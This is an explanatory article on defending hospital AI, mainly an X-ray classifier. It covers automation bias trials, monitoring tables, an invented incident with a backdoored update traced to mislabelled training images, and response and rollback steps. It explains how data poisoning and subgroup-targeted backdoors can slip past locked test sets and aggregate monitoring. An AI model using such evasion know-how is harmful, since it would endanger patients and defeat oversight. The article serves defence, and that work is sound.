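Training in AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. One group could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the 44 doctors chose to consult the recommendations, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

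One common proposal is for the clinician to read the case and record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The software should lock that first diagnosis so that the hospital can later see which opinions changed and why. This takes extra time, and its value against a hostile model is still uncertain. Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied workflows for 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, but they aimed to get more benefit from a capable AI system rather than to resist a compromised one.

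When a classifier orders the worklist, a limit on how long any X-ray may wait helps protect patients. If every X-ray reaches a radiologist within, say, four hours, a false low score can't delay the reading for longer than that. Having radiologists read each image before they see the classifier's output can't prevent the delay, because the classifier sets the order before anyone opens an image.

Warnings about specific cases may also help. In another randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in AI reviewed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Those who saw a traffic-light warning based on ratings from three other models scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But if an attacker has planted false text in the patient's record, the other models will probably read it too.

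Other plausible designs can make decisions worse. Sivaraman and colleagues found that a less prescriptive form of advice led to the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions, fewer than with simple recommendations. Explanations can help, but in an experiment with medical students they made decisions worse when the algorithm was wrong. A hospital should therefore test a review design with incorrect AI answers before adopting it. A suitable measure, from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, is how often doctors submit a diagnosis that matches an incorrect AI suggestion.

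### What monitoring can measure

Monitoring can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single case. It is necessary even without an attacker, because differences in patients and local practice can substantially change a model's performance, as *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* notes.

| Signal | What staff compare with the normal level | Possible sign of an attack | Innocent explanation |
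|---|---|---|---|
| Input mix | Patients' ages, scanners, image brightness | Unusual files from one source | A new scanner or clinic |
| Output rate | Share of X-rays flagged | A sudden or steady fall | Fewer sick patients |
| Performance by patient group | Misses by age, sex, site and scanner | Misses concentrated in one group | Too few such patients in the training data |
| Clinician overrides | How often staff reject the output | A rise after an update | New staff or a new protocol |
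| Query patterns | Number and similarity of queries per account | Many near-identical images | A technical test |

A low override rate is ambiguous. It can mean that the model is accurate or that clinicians have stopped checking.

Output rates are easy to collect but may change little when a model gets worse. Suppose that 3 of the hospital's 300 daily X-rays show a collapsed lung. The classifier finds 90% of these and also flags 3% of the other X-rays, so it flags about 11.6 a day. A poisoned update then lowers the share it finds to 72%. The number of flags falls to about 11.1 a day, but the daily count typically varies by more than 3 by chance. The hospital would need about five months of counts for the fall to reach two standard deviations.

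Counting the misses directly is much faster. Of the 90 collapsed lungs in a month, the classifier would normally miss 9, but after the update it would miss about 25.

Even that count can hide a targeted attack. If one group makes up 5% of patients, it accounts for four or five collapsed lungs a month. An attack that halves the classifier's success in that group adds only about two misses to the hospital's monthly total, well within normal variation. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* warns that a tool with good average performance may still be dangerous for subgroups. The hospital has to count each group separately, and for small groups it may need to combine data from several months or hospitals.

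### Slow poisoning, ordinary drift and late diagnoses

Slow poisoning can look like drift, a gradual change in patients, equipment or medical practice that alters how well a model works. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a poisoned model that misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups. Staff might attribute the errors to known healthcare disparities and not look for an attacker. Privacy rules can further delay detection by restricting how investigators link records across patients and hospitals.

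Counting missed diagnoses also requires knowing which patients were ill. For a collapsed lung, the radiologist's report usually confirms this within days. A missed lung cancer may be discovered only when the patient develops symptoms, and a patient whom the software has cleared is less likely to get the scan or biopsy that would reveal the error. If diagnoses take six months, a hospital with 300 X-rays a day will have run about 54,000 through the compromised model by then.

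A hospital can keep a locked set of old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses to check whether a drop in performance comes from the model or its inputs. If the current version performs as well on these X-rays as it did at installation, but worse on new patients, the patients, scanners or incoming images have changed. If a new version performs worse than its predecessor on the same old X-rays, the model has changed. Investigators can use either result to decide where to look, though neither proves bad intent.

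A backdoored model can pass this test because the old images don't contain the backdoor's trigger. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model with older ones. Running new X-rays through the current model and its two previous versions could reveal a recent change, but not poisoning already present in all three.

### An incident with the X-ray classifier

In this invented incident, the hospital installs version 8 of the classifier on 1 March. On 10 April, a radiologist notices that three patients with collapsed lungs waited near the bottom of the list that week. All three were X-rayed on the same portable machine.

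The Health Sector Coordinating Council divides the response to an AI incident into detection, triage, containment, recovery and review. The table applies these stages to the classifier. Staff can't create most of the records in the last column once an attack has begun.

| Step | What staff do | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compare misses by scanner and model version | A log of every score, scanner and version, plus the final diagnoses |
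| Decide on withdrawal | Switch off, roll back or restrict the model | A named person with the authority to decide at any hour, and a list of systems that use the score |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the model file, settings, logs and images | Logs that the intruder cannot edit and the hospital keeps long enough |
| Identify patients | List every X-ray that version 8 scored | A link from each score to a patient and examination |
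| Re-read scans | Have radiologists read them without the score | Original images, fingerprints to verify them, and the first reports |
| Restore | Install a version known to be good | A signed copy of the model with its settings, and a record of its training data |
| Revalidate | Test it on local X-rays | A locked test set and the results from the first installation |

If version 7 is ready, returning to it is better than switching the classifier off or continuing to use version 8. If it isn't ready, switching the classifier off may not be the safest choice, because version 8 still helps most patients if the fault affects only the portable machine. But staff don't yet know how far the fault extends. If software clears patients without a radiologist reading their images, the hospital should withdraw it at once, because those patients may never be reassessed.

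Staff should make the copies before the rollback, since installing version 7 could overwrite the file investigators need, and should record a hash of each copy. They should also disconnect a suspect server from the network but leave it running if they can, because switching it off erases the contents of its memory.

Version 8 has scored about 12,000 X-rays in 40 days. Radiologists have already read them, so the first task is to search their reports for collapsed lungs and check how long each of those patients waited. There should be around 120 cases. Some radiologists may have looked less carefully at images with a low score, but re-reading all the images would take 200 hours at one minute each.

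A quicker approach is to re-read the 1,200 images from the portable machine first, which takes 20 hours. The hospital can then run version 7 on the other 10,800 and re-read those for which the two versions give different results. If the results differ for 3%, that adds 324 images, or a little over five hours. Patients who may still be untreated take priority. This approach doesn't help if an intruder has altered the images, so staff have to check the fingerprints or fetch fresh copies from the scanner before anyone re-reads them.

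Meanwhile, the supplier traces the fault to 250 training images that one account had labelled as healthy. It must also check whether version 7 was trained on any of them, because if it was, restoring that version could bring back an earlier form of the same backdoor. The account needs new credentials, or the attacker can try again.

Before the repaired version goes back into use, the hospital tests it on the locked set and on the images from the incident. If the locked set contains 200 confirmed collapsed lungs, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the test can reveal a large drop in sensitivity but not a small one. The classifier can then run for two weeks without its scores affecting the list, while staff compare the scores with the radiologists' reports.

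### Rollback and working without the model

Rolling back to an earlier model can conflict with the version check that stops an intruder from reinstalling an old one. The supplier can resolve this by signing a short list of approved fallback versions and removing any that become unsafe.

If a model runs in the supplier's cloud, the hospital may have no earlier version of its own to restore, and the supplier may already have retired the old one. The contract should therefore specify how long the supplier will keep old versions available and how quickly it must restore one.

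If no trusted version exists, the hospital has to work manually. For the X-ray classifier, referring doctors can mark each request as urgent or routine, and radiologists can read the urgent ones first and phone any dangerous finding to the ward. If ransomware has also locked the archive, staff may have to read images at the scanner, keep a paper list and enter the results later. The disruption at Synnovis lasted for months, so a plan that covers only a few hours is inadequate.

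Guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council covers manual fallback, failures that spread from one system to another and deadlines for suppliers to report incidents. A hospital and its supplier can test such plans in a joint exercise, for example by starting on a Sunday night and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who can disable the cloud model, obtain its logs and list the affected patients. Switching the classifier off for a real, well-staffed shift would show whether staff still know the manual routine.

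### Whom to notify

The hospital should tell the supplier early, because other hospitals may be running the same version. Its legal duties depend on what happened to the data and the patients:

| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach notification, US | Unauthorised access to or use or disclosure of unencrypted patient data | The hospital tells patients and the health department, and the media for large breaches | 60 days from discovery; yearly to the department for fewer than 500 patients |
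| FDA device reporting, US | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The hospital tells the manufacturer, and the FDA as well after a death | 10 working days |
| GDPR, EU | Loss, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The hospital tells the data protection authority, and patients if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority |
| Medical Device Regulation, EU | A serious incident with a device | The manufacturer tells the national regulator | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

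An intruder who edits X-rays in the archive would normally trigger HIPAA's duty to report a breach, because editing requires access to patient data. A backdoor that arrived in the supplier's update might not, because it can work without anyone outside the hospital seeing that data. If the attack delayed care but caused no serious injury, US device law would not require the hospital to report the delays either. An attack on a clinical model could therefore go unreported, which is another reason not to treat the absence of confirmed cases as strong evidence that no attacks have occurred. Patients whose care suffered should be told even if no law requires it.

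### Updates as a security event

An update can repair a weakness, but it also brings new code and a changed model into the hospital, as version 8 did. Suppliers also keep retraining language models, and performance can shift over time, as Mount Sinai's Girish Nadkarni points out in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*.

After checking the signature, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same X-rays and examine each case where they disagree, as well as the averages. Suppose version 7 finds 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the locked set and version 8 finds 184. The four extra cases could be the net result of version 8 finding 12 that version 7 missed and missing 8 that version 7 found. If 7 of those 8 came from one portable machine, the hospital has good reason to hold the update, which could have prevented the harm in the invented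 incident.

Language models need repeated testing. The Mount Sinai team behind the study of safety reminders suggests automating safety tests and rerunning them after each model update, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. Nordqvist reports that answers vary between runs, so one run per question is not enough. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it, ten tests have a 35% chance, and it takes 29 tests to bring the chance below 5%.

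Staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests miss. The new version first runs silently, then sets the order for one site, then for the whole hospital, with the old version ready throughout. This can take weeks, which is too slow for a software flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Suppliers should therefore issue urgent security patches separately from changes to the model, so a hospital can install the patch immediately and still test the new model properly.

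### How ready hospitals are

There is little independent evidence on readiness, and the studies that Rajput and colleagues reviewed did not cover recovery. Imprivata's survey on unapproved AI tools suggests that many hospitals would struggle to list the systems affected by an incident, but Imprivata sells security products. The weak response to the warnings from Yaben and colleagues is more independent evidence, but it concerns network settings rather than a compromised model, and some of the owners were not hospitals.

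A hospital can test its readiness to recover from an attack in an afternoon. It can pick a date three months ago and ask staff to name the version of the classifier in use that day, list every patient that version scored and retrieve a working copy of it.
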